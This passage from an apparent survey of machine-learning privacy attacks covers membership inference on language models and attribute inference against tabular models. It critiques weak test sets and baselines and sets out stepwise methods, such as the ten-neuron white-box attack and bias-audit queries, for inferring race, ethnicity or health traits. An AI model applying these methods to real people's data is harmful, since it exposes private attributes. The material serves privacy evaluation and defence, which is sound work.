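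Both results come from tests with equal numbers of members and non-members. A precision of 95% in such a test falls to 68% when only 10% of the records are members. Wang and colleagues also set each threshold using the target's membership labels, which an outsider would not have. An outsider could therefore expect worse results from the combination, though an auditor who holds the training data could use it as it stands.

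### Non-members who differ in more than membership

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on patients admitted up to the end of 2024, and an auditor uses patients from 2025 as the non-members. If the hospital adopted new procedure codes in January 2025, the codes alone separate the two groups. An attack that responds to the codes will score well, but it may not detect anything about who was in the training data.

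Tests on language models often have this problem. These models predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and most attacks on them start from the probability the model assigns to each token of a text. Many developers do not publish their training data, so testers have often built test sets afterwards by date, counting texts from before the model's training cutoff as members and later texts as non-members. But later texts mention events, products and people that earlier texts could not have mentioned.

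In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) tested simple "blind" classifiers that use only the texts and never query the model. On several published test sets, these classifiers distinguished members from non-members better than the best reported attacks. They conclude that the attacks may extract no actual membership information, and that nobody should rely on them to detect copyrighted training data or to check that a model has forgotten something.

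The finding shows that the test cannot distinguish an attack that detects membership from one that detects dates, though it does not prove that a given attack relies on dates. Hayes and colleagues note that attacks tested on sets split by date have reported an AUC of about 0.8, while the same kinds of attack often barely beat guessing when members and non-members come from the same source. An auditor can run the check on any data, including hospital records, by training a classifier on the test records alone. If the classifier does better than chance, members and non-members differ in something besides membership.

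Recent benchmarks address the problem through the design of the test set. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) uses the open OLMo 2 models, whose training data are public, and matches members with non-members on text quality, date and vocabulary. It also includes a deliberately mismatched version, with the same non-members but randomly drawn members, so researchers can see how much of an attack's score comes from the mismatch.

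In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use copies of a model saved partway through training. They treat texts the model had already processed as members and texts it had yet to process as non-members. Both come from the same distribution, so the groups differ only by chance. The method works for any model with public training data and saved intermediate copies, and they applied it to models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. It measures what the partly trained copy reveals, which may differ from what the finished model does.

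The most controlled test assigns membership by coin flip. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, repeated the last main training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a model with a billion weights, using the developers' own data in the same order. Before the run they formed 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly scientific papers, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The documents in each pair came from the same type of source and were similar in length and in difficulty for the model. A coin flip decided which one went into the training data. The comparison was the official model, which was trained on the same data without these documents.

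They also searched the 8.3 terabytes of official training data for passages of 40 words or more that matched their supposedly new documents, and replaced 156 candidates that overlapped.

Even with this design, the new model differed from its twin in a way that an attacker could mistake for membership. Most of the inserted text was scientific papers, so the new model became better at predicting papers in general. Its average log-probability per token on papers it had never seen was 0.042 higher than the twin's, while being in the training data added only 0.023 for a paper inserted once. An attacker who compared a suspected paper with non-members from Wikipedia would mostly detect that the model had read other papers. Similarly, a model trained mainly on one clinic's patients may fit all of that clinic's patients better, members or not, so an auditor needs non-members from the same clinic.

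### What shadow-model attacks find in language models

Attacks that use only the target model did poorly on Banaei and colleagues' matched pairs. Scoring documents by their loss gave an AUC of 0.519, and the best of these attacks reached 0.566. None found more than 1.6% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. These attacks mainly measure how hard a text is to predict, and matching on difficulty removes that signal.

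A comparison model improves the attack, and the closer it is to the target, the more it helps. For documents inserted once, Banaei and colleagues subtracted each document's log-probability under a comparison model from its log-probability under the target. The AUC was 0.603 when the comparison was the published model from before the last training stage, 0.745 when it was a model trained by the same recipe on the same data in a different order, and 0.767 when it was the twin, which no real attacker would have.

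Even with the twin for comparison, the attack could rarely identify an individual document as a member. In 85% of pairs, the document that went into the training data gained more probability than its twin, but the typical gain was small, making each token about 2% more probable, and it varied a lot between documents. With one threshold for all documents, the attack found 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 0.19% at a rate of 0.1%. At the 1% rate, precision would be 79% if half of the candidates were members, 17% if 5% were, and 0.8% if 0.2% were. The inserted documents made up roughly 0.2% of the training stage.

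Adjusting the score for how much the difference varied from token to token within each document raised the share of members found at a 1% false-positive rate to 8.8%. Keeping the simpler score but setting a separate threshold for each type of source raised the share to 16.5% on average, though the attack found 52% of the StackExchange posts and only 5.5% of the full scientific papers. This gain also depends on a very close comparison model, since the average was 8.2% with the retrained model instead of the twin.

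Repetition makes a document much easier to find. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack found 6% of scientific papers inserted once, 14% of those inserted twice, 41% of those inserted four times and 79% of those inserted eight times. Banaei and colleagues caution that there were only about 100 pairs for each number of copies above one, so one or two non-members determined each of those thresholds. Even with eight copies, precision would be 13% if only 0.2% of candidates were members.

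It is also much easier to show that a developer used a collection than to show that it used one document. An 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level required 13 matched pairs with the twin, 14 with the retrained model and 87 with the published earlier model. A collection might be one person's posts, but the test requires a comparable non-member for each document. A general shift like the one for scientific papers also does not average out as the collection grows.

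A document's trace in the model fades as training continues. Documents inserted in the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21% of their initial effect. But they were about as easy to detect at the end as documents inserted later, because training makes larger adjustments early in the stage, which made their initial effect stronger. The later training that turned the model into a chat assistant left 89% of the average effect in place.

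Hayes and colleagues had the advantage of many shadow models, but their models were smaller and trained from scratch. They drew members and non-members at random from the same collection of web text, so the two groups did not differ systematically in date. When they trained each model for one pass over an amount of text suited to its size, as developers usually do, LiRA's AUC stayed below 0.7. The AUC was 0.699 for a model with 85 million weights, 0.547 for one with 489 million, and 0.553 for the largest, with about a billion, so it did not rise steadily with size.

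The attack worked better on models trained repeatedly on the same text. Its AUC was 0.744 on a model that went through half of the text twice, compared with 0.620 on a model that went through all of it once. It reached 0.797 on another model after ten passes.

Hayes and colleagues also checked the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores, out of about 14 million, for a model with 140 million weights. Of those 1,000, 713 were members, a precision of 71% when half of all candidates were members. By the formula, the precision would be about 22% if 10% of candidates were members and 2% if 1% were.

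Individual decisions were also unstable. For many texts, the chance that LiRA would identify them as members was close to one half and varied by about 14 percentage points on average, so a different training order could reverse the decision. Longer texts and those that came late in training tended to be more vulnerable to the attack.

Recognising a text also did not mean that anyone could retrieve it. Hayes and colleagues tested whether the model would reproduce the members among those 1,000 texts when given their opening words. An attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of retrieving the easiest one.

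These results come from small models and, in Banaei and colleagues' case, from documents that made up about 0.1% of one late stage of training, so they do not settle how much the largest commercial models reveal. But they do show that a high score on a set split by date is poor evidence that an attack works, since far better equipped attackers do worse when the non-members are comparable to the members.

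### Criticism of the standard metrics

Baidoo and Diboo (2026) argue in *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* that accuracy and AUC are fundamentally insufficient for language models. They examine four studies, three of which report AUCs from about 0.5 to 0.7. These figures are hard to compare because the studies differ in their models, data and assumptions about the attacker. Baidoo and Diboo ask researchers to report the true-positive rate at false-positive rates of 1% or less, include simple baselines, draw members and non-members from the same period, and report results for pretraining and later training stages separately.

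Most of this is sound, and their strongest point is that no metric can correct for a bad test set. If members and non-members come from different years, the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate is as misleading as the AUC. But they misclassify one of their main examples, Hayes and colleagues' data, as a set assembled after training. Hayes and colleagues chose the members at random before training each model.

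Their own proposal has the weakness they criticise. It combines five signals of leakage into a membership score for each record, using weights learned from labelled members and non-members, so a mismatched test set would distort the weights. It then averages the scores of members and non-members together. With equal numbers of each, a model where every record scores 0.5 would get the same result as one where every member scores 0.9 and every non-member 0.1, although the attack can tell members from non-members only in the second.

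## Guessing a missing attribute from a model's outputs

A membership attack starts from a complete record. In attribute inference one entry is missing, and most attackers deal with the gap in the same way:

1. List the possible values of the missing attribute.
2. Fill in each value in turn, which gives several complete versions of the same record.
3. Send every version to the target model.
4. Choose the value that best fits the model's output and the person's known class, often after allowing for how common each value is.

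Suppose a hospital's model predicts whether a patient will be readmitted within a month. An attacker knows that a former patient was readmitted and everything in her record except whether she has diabetes. The attacker sends the model her record once with diabetes and once without, and compares the outputs.

The true version may fit better because diabetes makes readmission more likely for anyone, or because the model has memorised this patient's record. None of the rules below can distinguish these causes.

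*Robust Privacy* (2026) notes that studies typically assume the attacker knows all of the person's other attributes. For most of the rules, the attacker also needs to know the person's true class. The missing attribute must also be one of the model's inputs. If the hospital left diabetes out of the model, the two versions of the record would be the same query.

### Fredrikson's rule: fit times frequency

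Fredrikson and colleagues' warfarin model predicts a dose, so the attacker can check how far each version's prediction is from the dose the patient really takes. As Yeom and colleagues restate the rule, the attacker chooses the value *t* that maximises

Pr[*t*] · *f*(*y* − *M*(*v*, *t*))

Here *v* is what the attacker knows about the patient, *y* is the real dose, *M*(*v*, *t*) is the model's prediction with *t* filled in, and *f* is the curve that describes the model's errors.

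Suppose 60% of people have one genetic variant and 40% have another. The model predicts that a patient needs 35 mg a week with the common variant and 25 mg with the rarer one, and the patient takes 28 mg. If the model's errors follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 5 mg, the curve's height is 0.38 of its peak at an error of 7 mg and 0.84 at an error of 3 mg. The attacker multiplies each height by the variant's frequency, which gives 0.6 × 0.38 = 0.23 for the common variant and 0.4 × 0.84 = 0.34 for the rarer one, and so guesses the rarer variant.

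For classifiers, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart replaced the error curve with the model's confusion matrix in 2015. The entry *C*[*y*, *y*′] is the share of records of true class *y* for which the model predicts class *y*′. The attacker chooses the *t* that maximises

Pr[*t*] · *C*[*y*, *y*′ₜ]

where *y*′ₜ is the class the model predicts with *t* filled in. This rule uses only the predicted class. If the model predicts the same class for every version, the matrix entry is the same each time and the attacker simply guesses the most common value.

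Jayaraman and Evans object that using Pr[*t*], the share of the whole population with the trait, treats the attributes as independent. Diabetes is more common among older people, for example, so the attacker should use Pr[*t* | *v*], the probability of the trait for someone with this patient's other attributes.

### How much the trait changes the output

Yeom and colleagues worked out when this kind of attack does better on members than on other people. They took a trait with two equally common values that changes the model's prediction by a fixed amount τ, which they call its influence. The attacker picks the value that gives the smaller error, and is right unless the model's error exceeds τ/2 in the wrong direction. If the errors have a standard deviation of σ_S for members and σ_D for the population, the attribute advantage is

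Φ(τ / 2σ_S) − Φ(τ / 2σ_D)

with Φ as in the formula for a patient's AUC. The table applies this to the earlier model of hospital stays, where σ_S is 1 day and σ_D is 2 days.

| Influence of the trait on the prediction | Right for members | Right for others | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 days | 54.0% | 52.0% | 2.0 points |
| 2 days | 84.1% | 69.1% | 15.0 points |
| 10 days | about 100% | 99.4% | 0.6 points |

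The same overfitted model gives the attacker a large advantage on members only when the trait has a moderate influence on the model's output. If the trait has almost no influence, the attacker can do little better than guess, and if its influence is very large, the attacker can easily infer it for members and non-members alike.

### A membership test as the judge

Besides turning attribute attacks into membership attacks, Yeom and colleagues built a converter for the opposite direction, but it loses some of the strength. The attacker picks one of the *m* possible values at random, fills it in and runs a membership test on the completed record. If the test flags the record as a member, the attacker guesses that value, and otherwise makes no guess. The attacker can be right only after picking the true value, which happens one time in *m*, so

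attribute advantage = membership advantage / *m*

Suppose the membership test flags 42% of members and 2% of non-members, as in the invented test on 1,000 candidates. For a trait with two values, the attacker names the right one for 21% of members and 1% of non-members, an advantage of 20 points. With seven values, as for race in some census data, the advantage is under 6 points. In both cases the attacker is right less often than random guessing would be, because the attacker usually declines to guess.

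The theorem doesn't cover wrong guesses. Half the time, the attacker tests a member's record with the wrong value filled in. This altered record was not in the training data, but it differs from a training record in only one entry. If the test flags 2% of such records, 95% of the attacker's guesses about members are right. If it flags 30% because they resemble the real records so closely, only 58% of the guesses are right. A tester using this construction should measure the membership test on altered copies of members' records as well as on ordinary non-members.

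The version that Yeom and colleagues tried on real data tests every value and uses the population's frequencies to choose among those that pass:

choose the *t* that maximises Pr[*t*] · *O*(*v*, *t*, *y*)

where *O* is 1 if the membership test flags the completed record and 0 if it does not. If several versions pass, the attacker guesses the most common value among them. If none passes, there is no guess.

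The attack assumes that the attacker can rebuild the rest of the record, has a short list of possible values for the missing entry, knows how common each value is, and has a membership test that works on this model. The attack therefore depends on membership inference. If the test flags the record equally often whichever value is filled in, the attacker can only guess from how common each value is.

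Differential privacy also limits attribute advantage. Yeom and colleagues proved that it caps membership advantage at e^ε − 1, and the same cap applies to attribute advantage because any attribute attack can be converted into a membership attack with equal advantage. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can guess the attribute correctly for members at most 10.5 percentage points more often than for non-members, though the attacker may still be accurate for both groups.

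### Using the confidence directly

A membership test reduces the model's output to yes or no, which discards information. Jayaraman and Evans therefore dropped the test and compared the confidence values themselves. Their confidence-based attack chooses the value that maximises *V*, the model's confidence in the person's true class. The weighted version multiplies this by the probability of the trait:

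Pr[*t* | *v*] · *V*(*v*, *t*)

Suppose population statistics give the former patient a 0.3 probability of having diabetes. Someone without the model would guess that she doesn't have it. The model's confidence in her true class, "readmitted", is 0.6 with diabetes filled in and 0.2 without it. The weighted scores are 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for diabetes and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for no diabetes, so an attacker with the model would guess that she has it.

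The model could do this because its confidence was three times as high with diabetes as without. The odds against diabetes were 7 to 3, so any ratio above 2.33 would have outweighed them. If the confidence values were accurate probabilities, the weighted rule would be Bayes' theorem, and the probability of diabetes would be 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.14), or 56%. An overfitted model's confidence values are often too extreme, so the 56% may be unreliable even when the ranking of the two values is right.

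### Mehnaz and colleagues: right and wrong predictions

In *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022), Mehnaz, Dibbo and colleagues proposed a rule that needs neither population statistics nor a confusion matrix. They based it on the expectation that the model is more likely to be right, and more confident, when the record contains the true value of the missing attribute.

- If the model predicts the true class for only one value, the attacker guesses that value.
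- If it predicts the true class for several values, the attacker guesses the one with the highest confidence.
- If it never predicts the true class, the attacker guesses the value for which the model is least confident in its wrong prediction.

For a model with two classes, this attack is equivalent to the unweighted confidence rule. The model predicts the true class exactly when its confidence in that class is above one half, and low confidence in the wrong class means high confidence in the right one. Jayaraman and Evans got identical accuracy from the two attacks on their two-class census model, but different results on their hospital model, which has 100 classes.

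The next table applies all five rules to the former patient and to a second patient who was also readmitted. Both have a 0.3 probability of diabetes. For the second patient, the model's confidence in "readmitted" is 0.95 with diabetes and 0.90 without. In the confusion matrix, the model predicts readmission for 80% of patients who are readmitted. The membership test flags any record with a confidence of at least 0.5.

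| Rule | First patient: with diabetes, without | Guess | Second patient: with diabetes, without | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fredrikson | 0.24, 0.14 | Diabetes | 0.24, 0.56 | No diabetes |
| Yeom | 0.3, 0 | Diabetes | 0.3, 0.7 | No diabetes |
| Confidence | 0.6, 0.2 | Diabetes | 0.95, 0.90 | Diabetes |
| Mehnaz | Right, wrong | Diabetes | Right with 0.95, right with 0.90 | Diabetes |
| Weighted confidence | 0.18, 0.14 | Diabetes | 0.285, 0.63 | No diabetes |

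The rules disagree about the second patient, for whom the model's outputs hardly depend on diabetes. The two rules that ignore the trait's frequency guess diabetes based on a difference of 0.05. When a trait is rare, guessing from such small differences will produce many false positives.

Mehnaz and colleagues also built an attack that needs only predicted classes. The attacker collects the records for which only one value of the trait makes the model predict the true class, and labels each record with that value. The attacker then trains a new model on these records to predict the trait from the other attributes and the true class, and applies it to everyone. In one test on census records, where the attacker tried to learn whether people were married, 9,263 of 35,222 training records qualified, and 78% of their labels were correct. In another test, on a neural network trained on survey answers,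 only 56% of the labels were correct.

Rounding or blurring the confidence values does not stop this attack, because the attack does not use them. It also handles unknown attributes better than the confidence rule, which requires the attacker to try every combination of them and so multiplies the number of queries. The new model relies mostly on the true class and can work with some other attributes missing. However, the attacker must know the true classes of many training records.

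### Reading the trait from ten neurons

The rules above choose a value for each person. An attacker may instead want a list of people who probably have one particular trait. Jayaraman and Evans build such a list by filling in the trait for every candidate, ranking the candidates by any of the scores and flagging those above a threshold.

They used this approach for what they describe as the first practical white-box attack of the kind. Their target model predicted surgical procedures from Texas hospital records, using two hidden layers of 256 neurons each, and the trait was Hispanic ethnicity. The attack has five steps:

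1. The attacker takes records of people whose ethnicity is known and changes the entry to "Hispanic" in all of them.
2. The attacker runs the records through the model and notes how strongly each neuron activates.
3. For each neuron, the attacker calculates the correlation between its activation and whether the person really is Hispanic, and keeps the ten neurons with the highest correlations.
4. The attacker fills in "Hispanic" for a candidate, runs the record through the model and scales the ten activations to between 0 and 1.
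5. The candidate's score is the average of the ten, with each neuron weighted by its correlation.

The first step keeps the attacker from selecting neurons that merely respond to the ethnicity entry. Since every record has the same entry, the activations can differ only because of the other attributes, so the neurons measure how well the rest of the record fits. The best neuron had a correlation of 0.39, where 1 is a perfect match, and the top ten averaged more than 0.27. Jayaraman and Evans tried 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100 neurons, and ten worked best.

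The attacker can also multiply the score by the population estimate Pr[*t* | *v*], as in the weighted confidence rule, or combine the two with a small decision tree. The attack helps most when the attacker has few records for estimating population statistics.

Another white-box method works even for traits that were never an input. It uses embeddings, the lists of internal activations that a model produces for each record. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) describes an attacker who collects embeddings for people whose trait is known, then trains a classifier to predict the trait from the embedding. A model built to recognise eye colour in profile pictures may reveal ethnicity this way.

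### Explanations shown with predictions

Some services return an explanation with each prediction, usually a number for every input attribute that shows how much it raised or lowered the output. In a simple linear model, the number for an attribute is its weight multiplied by the difference between the person's value and the average. For example, a model might add 0.1 days to a predicted hospital stay for each year of age, with an average age of 50. If the explanation gives age a contribution of +2 days, the patient is 70. Someone who obtains the explanation can work out the age this way without seeing the record.

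Duddu and Boutet (2022), in *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations*, inferred race and sex from explanations. They trained neural networks on four data sets, covering income, reoffending, law school grades and credit cards, and tested four explanation methods. The attacker has records of people whose race and sex are known, obtains an explanation for each record, and trains a classifier to predict the trait from the explanation. The attacker then sets the classifier's threshold on the same records.

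They ran the attack on models that had race and sex among their inputs and on models that did not. Without those inputs, the attack relies on proxies, which are other attributes that differ between groups and so change the explanation. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect attack. The table shows their published scores, averaged over the data sets and explanation methods, alongside those of an earlier attack that used only the predictions.

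| | Race, from explanations | Race, from predictions | Sex, from explanations | Sex, from predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait among the inputs | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Trait left out | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.79 |

Duddu and Boutet conclude that explanations reveal more about a trait than predictions do, whether or not the trait is one of the model's inputs. Their figures support this only when the trait is an input. When it is left out, explanations do no better than predictions for race and slightly worse for sex, and adding the predictions to the explanations didn't help.

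The scores of about 0.8 are also less impressive than they look. On the reoffending data, one explanation method gave a recall of 100% and a precision of 81% for sex. Calling every defendant male would give much the same result, because about four in five are men.

The attack infers a trait of the person whose record someone submitted for a prediction. Duddu and Boutet argue that the leak comes from memorisation, since race and sex had almost no correlation with the other attributes on average. But positive and negative correlations cancel in such an average, and Duddu and Boutet tested the attack on people whose records were not in the training data, so the model cannot have memorised those records.

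Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday draw the same distinction in their review of 25 studies, *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026). An attacker might practise on explanations of their own records and then use another customer's stolen or shared report. Differentially private training does not protect that customer, because it covers only training records. Oksuz and colleagues recommend comparing every such attack with and without the explanation, keeping everything else fixed.

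### Answers to bias audits

An organisation can also reveal protected attributes while checking that its model treats groups fairly. Lenders, for example, may not be allowed to ask about an applicant's race but must show that their decisions don't discriminate. Some lenders therefore separate the developers, who never see race, from a compliance team that does. The developers submit a model and the team replies with a measure of bias. One common measure is the statistical parity gap, which is the share of the advantaged group that the model accepts minus the share of the disadvantaged group that it accepts.

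Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2022) showed in *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?* that one answer to a query about a model's bias can be enough to identify a person's group. Suppose the test data contain 90 White and 10 Black applicants, and the developers submit a model that accepts only one of them. The White acceptance rate minus the Black acceptance rate is 1/90 (about 0.011) if that applicant is White and −1/10 if the applicant is Black. Such a model would look suspicious, but the developers can avoid this by submitting two normal models that differ only in their decision about the applicant. The difference between the two answers then reveals the applicant's group.

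The developers can do this for everyone. Each accepted applicant adds 1/90 or subtracts 1/10, so every answer is an equation with one unknown per person. 100 suitably different models give 100 equations. When one group is small, far fewer models are enough, because the developers can look for the solution with the fewest people in that group. Hamman and colleagues took 100 people from census data, about a tenth of them Black, and made 40 models by adding small random changes to the outputs of one ordinary model. The models averaged 86% accuracy, and the 40 answers revealed the race of all 100 people. With 25 answers, the guesses about race had a balanced accuracy of 63%. For 1,000 people, 400 answers were enough.

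The developers can still divide people into two groups if they are told the size of the gap but not its sign. They can often tell which group is which from the group sizes, or from knowing one person's race. A measure that compares only applicants who truly qualified for a loan reveals group membership only for those applicants.

Hamman and colleagues propose adding random noise to the answers so that changing one person's race hardly changes how likely any answer is. By their formula, a single answer about the 100 applicants at ε = 10 has typical noise of about 0.07. Someone using the one-applicant trick would still identify the group correctly about 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Forty answers under the same total guarantee need typical noise of almost 9, though the answers only range from −1 to 1. Hamman and colleagues report an average error of only 0.012 for 40 answers,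 which is hard to reconcile with the formula. The attack also requires the developers to know who is in the test data, so a compliance team can weaken it by using a separate set of people, though that set may represent the real applicants less well.

Correcting a model for bias can give an attacker another way to guess a missing attribute. *Do Fairness Interventions Come at the Cost of Privacy* (2025) found that an attacker who could query both the original and corrected versions, and compare their predictions for the same person, consistently did better than existing attribute attacks. Those existing attacks did not generally work better on corrected models.

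## Comparing attribute guesses with guesses made without the model

An attacker can often guess a trait from the rest of a person's record without any model, because ethnicity and illness vary with age, occupation and place, so a correct guess shows little by itself. A tester needs to know how well the attacker would have guessed without the model, and how well the same attack guesses traits of people whose records were not in the training data.

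### High accuracy without finding anyone

Jayaraman and Evans ran several black-box attacks on two data sets they had compiled. Texas-100X has 925,128 records of stays in 441 Texas hospitals in 2006, and the target model predicts which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. Census19 has records of 1,676,013 people from a 2019 US Census Bureau survey, and the target model predicts whether a person earns more than $90,000 a year. The table gives the share of people whose missing trait each method guessed correctly.

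| Method | Sex, census | Race, census | Sex, Texas | Ethnicity, Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the commonest value | 52% | 78% | 62% | 72% |
| Imputation | 59% | 82% | 66% | 72% |
| Membership test of Yeom and colleagues | 57% | 65% | 57% | 58% |
| Confidence | 63% | 6% | 62% | 64% |
| Right and wrong predictions (Mehnaz and colleagues) | 63% | 6% | 59% | 60% |
| Weighted confidence | 64% | 83% | 68% | 74% |

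In three of the four columns, always guessing the most common value does at least as well as every attack except weighted confidence. Race has seven values in the census data, so picking one at random would be right 14% of the time. Two of the attacks guess race correctly only 6% of the time, because they ignore how common each value is and often guess a rare race.

Weighted confidence does best in every column, but it includes imputation and beats imputation alone by only one to five points. Jayaraman and Evans call the two similar and conclude that the black-box attacks add little. The gain is probably real, since results varied by less than one point between trials, but it may not come from the model. The attack uses the person's true class, such as their income bracket, while the imputation formula uses only their other attributes. A fair comparison would give the imputation baseline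 everything the attacker has except the model.

Accuracy also doesn't show which people the attacker guesses correctly. Someone who answers "not Hispanic" for every Texas patient is right 72% of the time but identifies no Hispanic patients.

### Sensitive value inference

Jayaraman and Evans therefore defined a different task, sensitive value inference, in which the attacker looks for people with one value of the trait, usually a minority value such as "Hispanic". The attacker ranks candidates from the training data by any of the attack scores and names the top *k*. The tester calculates precision, the share of those *k* people who have the value.

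A random choice of candidates has a precision equal to the base rate, which is 28% for Hispanic ethnicity in the Texas data. Among 10,000 candidates, about 2,800 are Hispanic, so the recall of a list of 100 is at most 3.6%.

Precision measures the harm that matters most, a confident and correct guess that someone belongs to a minority. But every candidate comes from the training data, so precision alone cannot show whether being in that data affected the guesses.

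### Two baselines

For an imputation baseline, the attacker trains a predictor on other people's records and uses it to guess the missing trait without the model. The non-member baseline is the attack's success on people outside the training data, as in the attribute game of Yeom and colleagues.

In the earlier example of that game, the attacker named the right ethnicity for 78% of non-members and 80% of members. Suppose imputation would have been right for 65% of both groups. Releasing the model then raises the attacker's accuracy by 13 percentage points for everyone, and being in the training data adds 2 more for members. A patient who kept their record out of the training data would avoid only the 2-point increase, whereas a hospital that kept the model to itself would prevent all 15 points.

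Comparing an attack with guesses made without the model can mislead if the baseline is too weak. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (Francis and Wagner, 2025) gives the example of an attack that guesses the sex of construction workers with 98% accuracy. Because 98% of construction workers are men, a baseline that takes occupation into account is just as accurate, so the comparison shows no leak. A baseline of 50%, the share of men in the whole data set, would make the same attack look like a serious leak.

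*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) describes the most exact way to build a non-member baseline for synthetic data, which are artificial records that a program generates to resemble real ones. The tester generates the data once with the target person's record and once without it, and attacks both versions. Repeating this for every target takes a lot of computation, so testers usually hold out one group of people and attack them instead. The result then depends partly on the size of that group.

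In their 2024 paper, Francis and Wagner proposed a stricter baseline. The tester removes some people from the original data, trains a good predictor on the remaining records, and uses it to guess the removed people's traits. An attack counts as a vulnerability only if it beats this predictor. They tested the method on the records of 10,127 bank customers, holding out 3,039. The predictor estimated a customer's revolving balance to within 5% almost every time, probably because the balance is the credit limit minus the unused credit, and both were among the known attributes. The same method trained on a synthetic copy of the data did so only about 20% of the time. An attack with a precision of 50% would look like a leak against the synthetic baseline, even though a predictor trained on the original records does far better on people who are not in them.

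The original data do not always give the stronger baseline because, according to *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, a predictor trained on synthetic data that generalise well can be more accurate about outsiders than one trained on the real records. The held-out people must also be independent of the people in the training data. If a husband's record is in the training data and his wife, who shares his bank account, is in the held-out group, the predictor can use his details to guess hers, which makes the baseline too high.

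### The warfarin model

The warfarin study shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. Francis and Wagner report that Fredrikson and colleagues guessed patients' genetic markers 22% more accurately than guesses based only on how common each marker is. Fredrikson and colleagues concluded that the model was a privacy risk.

They had also run the attack on a validation set of patients they had kept out of the training data. It was only about 3% more accurate on the training patients. Francis and Wagner conclude that the model has no real vulnerability, because nearly all of the attack's success comes from medical facts that hold for any patient. People with certain markers need less warfarin, and a good dosing model has to reflect this.

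The 22% is also a poor measure of how much the model reveals, because its baseline ignores the patient's race, age, height and weight, all of which the attacker knows. An imputation baseline that used them might well be more accurate, which would make the model's gain smaller. The 3% doesn't measure how much the model reveals either, because it covers only the effect of being in the training data. A patient who wants to know whether the published model makes their genes easier to guess needs a third figure, the attack's gain over the best guess from demographics and dose without the model.

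### Race and ethnicity in the US census

The lack of a baseline also affected national policy. The US Census Bureau publishes tables of counts for each census block, an area that may have anywhere from a few residents to several hundred. Its researchers reconstructed individual records from the 2010 tables, linked them to data containing names, addresses, ages and sexes, and used the linked records to guess each person's race and ethnicity. The guesses had a precision of 38% and a recall of 18% when the linking used commercially or publicly available data, and a precision of 75% and a recall of 64% when it used the Bureau's internal data. The Bureau considered these results unacceptable and redesigned its privacy protection for the 2020 census.

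Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, tried a simpler guess, that everyone has the majority race and ethnicity of their block. This guess has a precision of 75% and a recall of 98% without any reconstruction, assuming the attacker has correct addresses. It is always right in blocks where everyone has the same race and ethnicity. Francis also points out that the Bureau says it permits such inferences. In the Bureau's example, 89.4% of Montana's respondents reported "White Alone", so anyone can guess with high confidence that a particular Montanan did too.

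The Bureau's researchers accepted the point and in 2023 published a new analysis that focused on people outside their block's majority, whom a guess based on the majority always gets wrong. Using data from outside the Bureau, the new attack reached 95% precision for about 908,000 of these people, or 0.3% of the population. Francis and Wagner say this is well above a simple statistical baseline and, as far as they know, a real vulnerability, though arguably not much of a risk.

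### The Texas and census experiments

Jayaraman and Evans compared attribute attacks with imputation in detail. For each data set, they trained a neural network on 50,000 randomly chosen records and drew 10,000 candidates from them. The attacker tried to find Hispanic patients in the Texas data, where the base rate was 28%, and Asian people in the census data, where it was about 6%.

The attacker had 5,000, 500 or 50 complete records of other people from the same source, and used them to train a neural network for imputation and to choose the ten neurons for the white-box attack. Each figure in the table is the number of correct names among the attacker's top 100, averaged over five runs. The combined attacks use a small decision tree to merge the attack's score with the imputation estimate.

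| Method | Hispanic, 5,000 records | Hispanic, 500 | Hispanic, 50 | Asian, 5,000 records | Asian, 500 | Asian, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation | 62 | 39 | 24 | 91 | 25 | 55 |
| Black-box attack | 28 | 28 | 28 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Black-box attack with imputation | 60 | 42 | 33 | 89 | 27 | 60 |
| White-box attack | 49 | 52 | 47 | 85 | 82 | 67 |
| White-box attack with imputation | 64 | 51 | 50 | 87 | 85 | 73 |

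The black-box attack, which ranks people by the model's confidence in their true class, does no better than picking people at random. Filling in "Hispanic" as a patient's ethnicity hardly changes how well the model predicts their procedure. When Jayaraman and Evans combined the model's confidence with imputation, the decision tree barely used the confidence.

An attacker with 5,000 records gains little from the model. Imputation finds 62 Hispanic patients in its top 100, and adding the white-box attack raises this to 64, well within the variation between runs. With 50 records, imputation finds 24 and the white-box attack finds 47. The model was trained on 50,000 patients and has learned which combinations of attributes are common among Hispanic ones, so the attacker needs only a few known cases to find the neurons that respond to these combinations.

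The white-box attack also helps an attacker whose records come from an unrepresentative source. When the 5,000 records came only from the 266 Texas hospitals with the fewest patients, where 19% of patients were Hispanic, imputation found 44 Hispanic patients and the white-box attack found 49. In the census data, an attacker with 500 records from the least populous areas found 46 Asian people by imputation and 85 with the white-box attack.

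Some of this lead may be due to weak imputation. Given 50 Texas records, imputation did worse than choosing at random. On the census data, it found 55 Asian people when given 50 records but only 25 when given 500, and more data should not make a good method worse. A small sample with few Asian people is hard to learn from, and a neural network may be a poor choice for it. A simpler predictor, or one that also used published population statistics, might have narrowed the gap.

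### Patients whom only the white-box attack exposed

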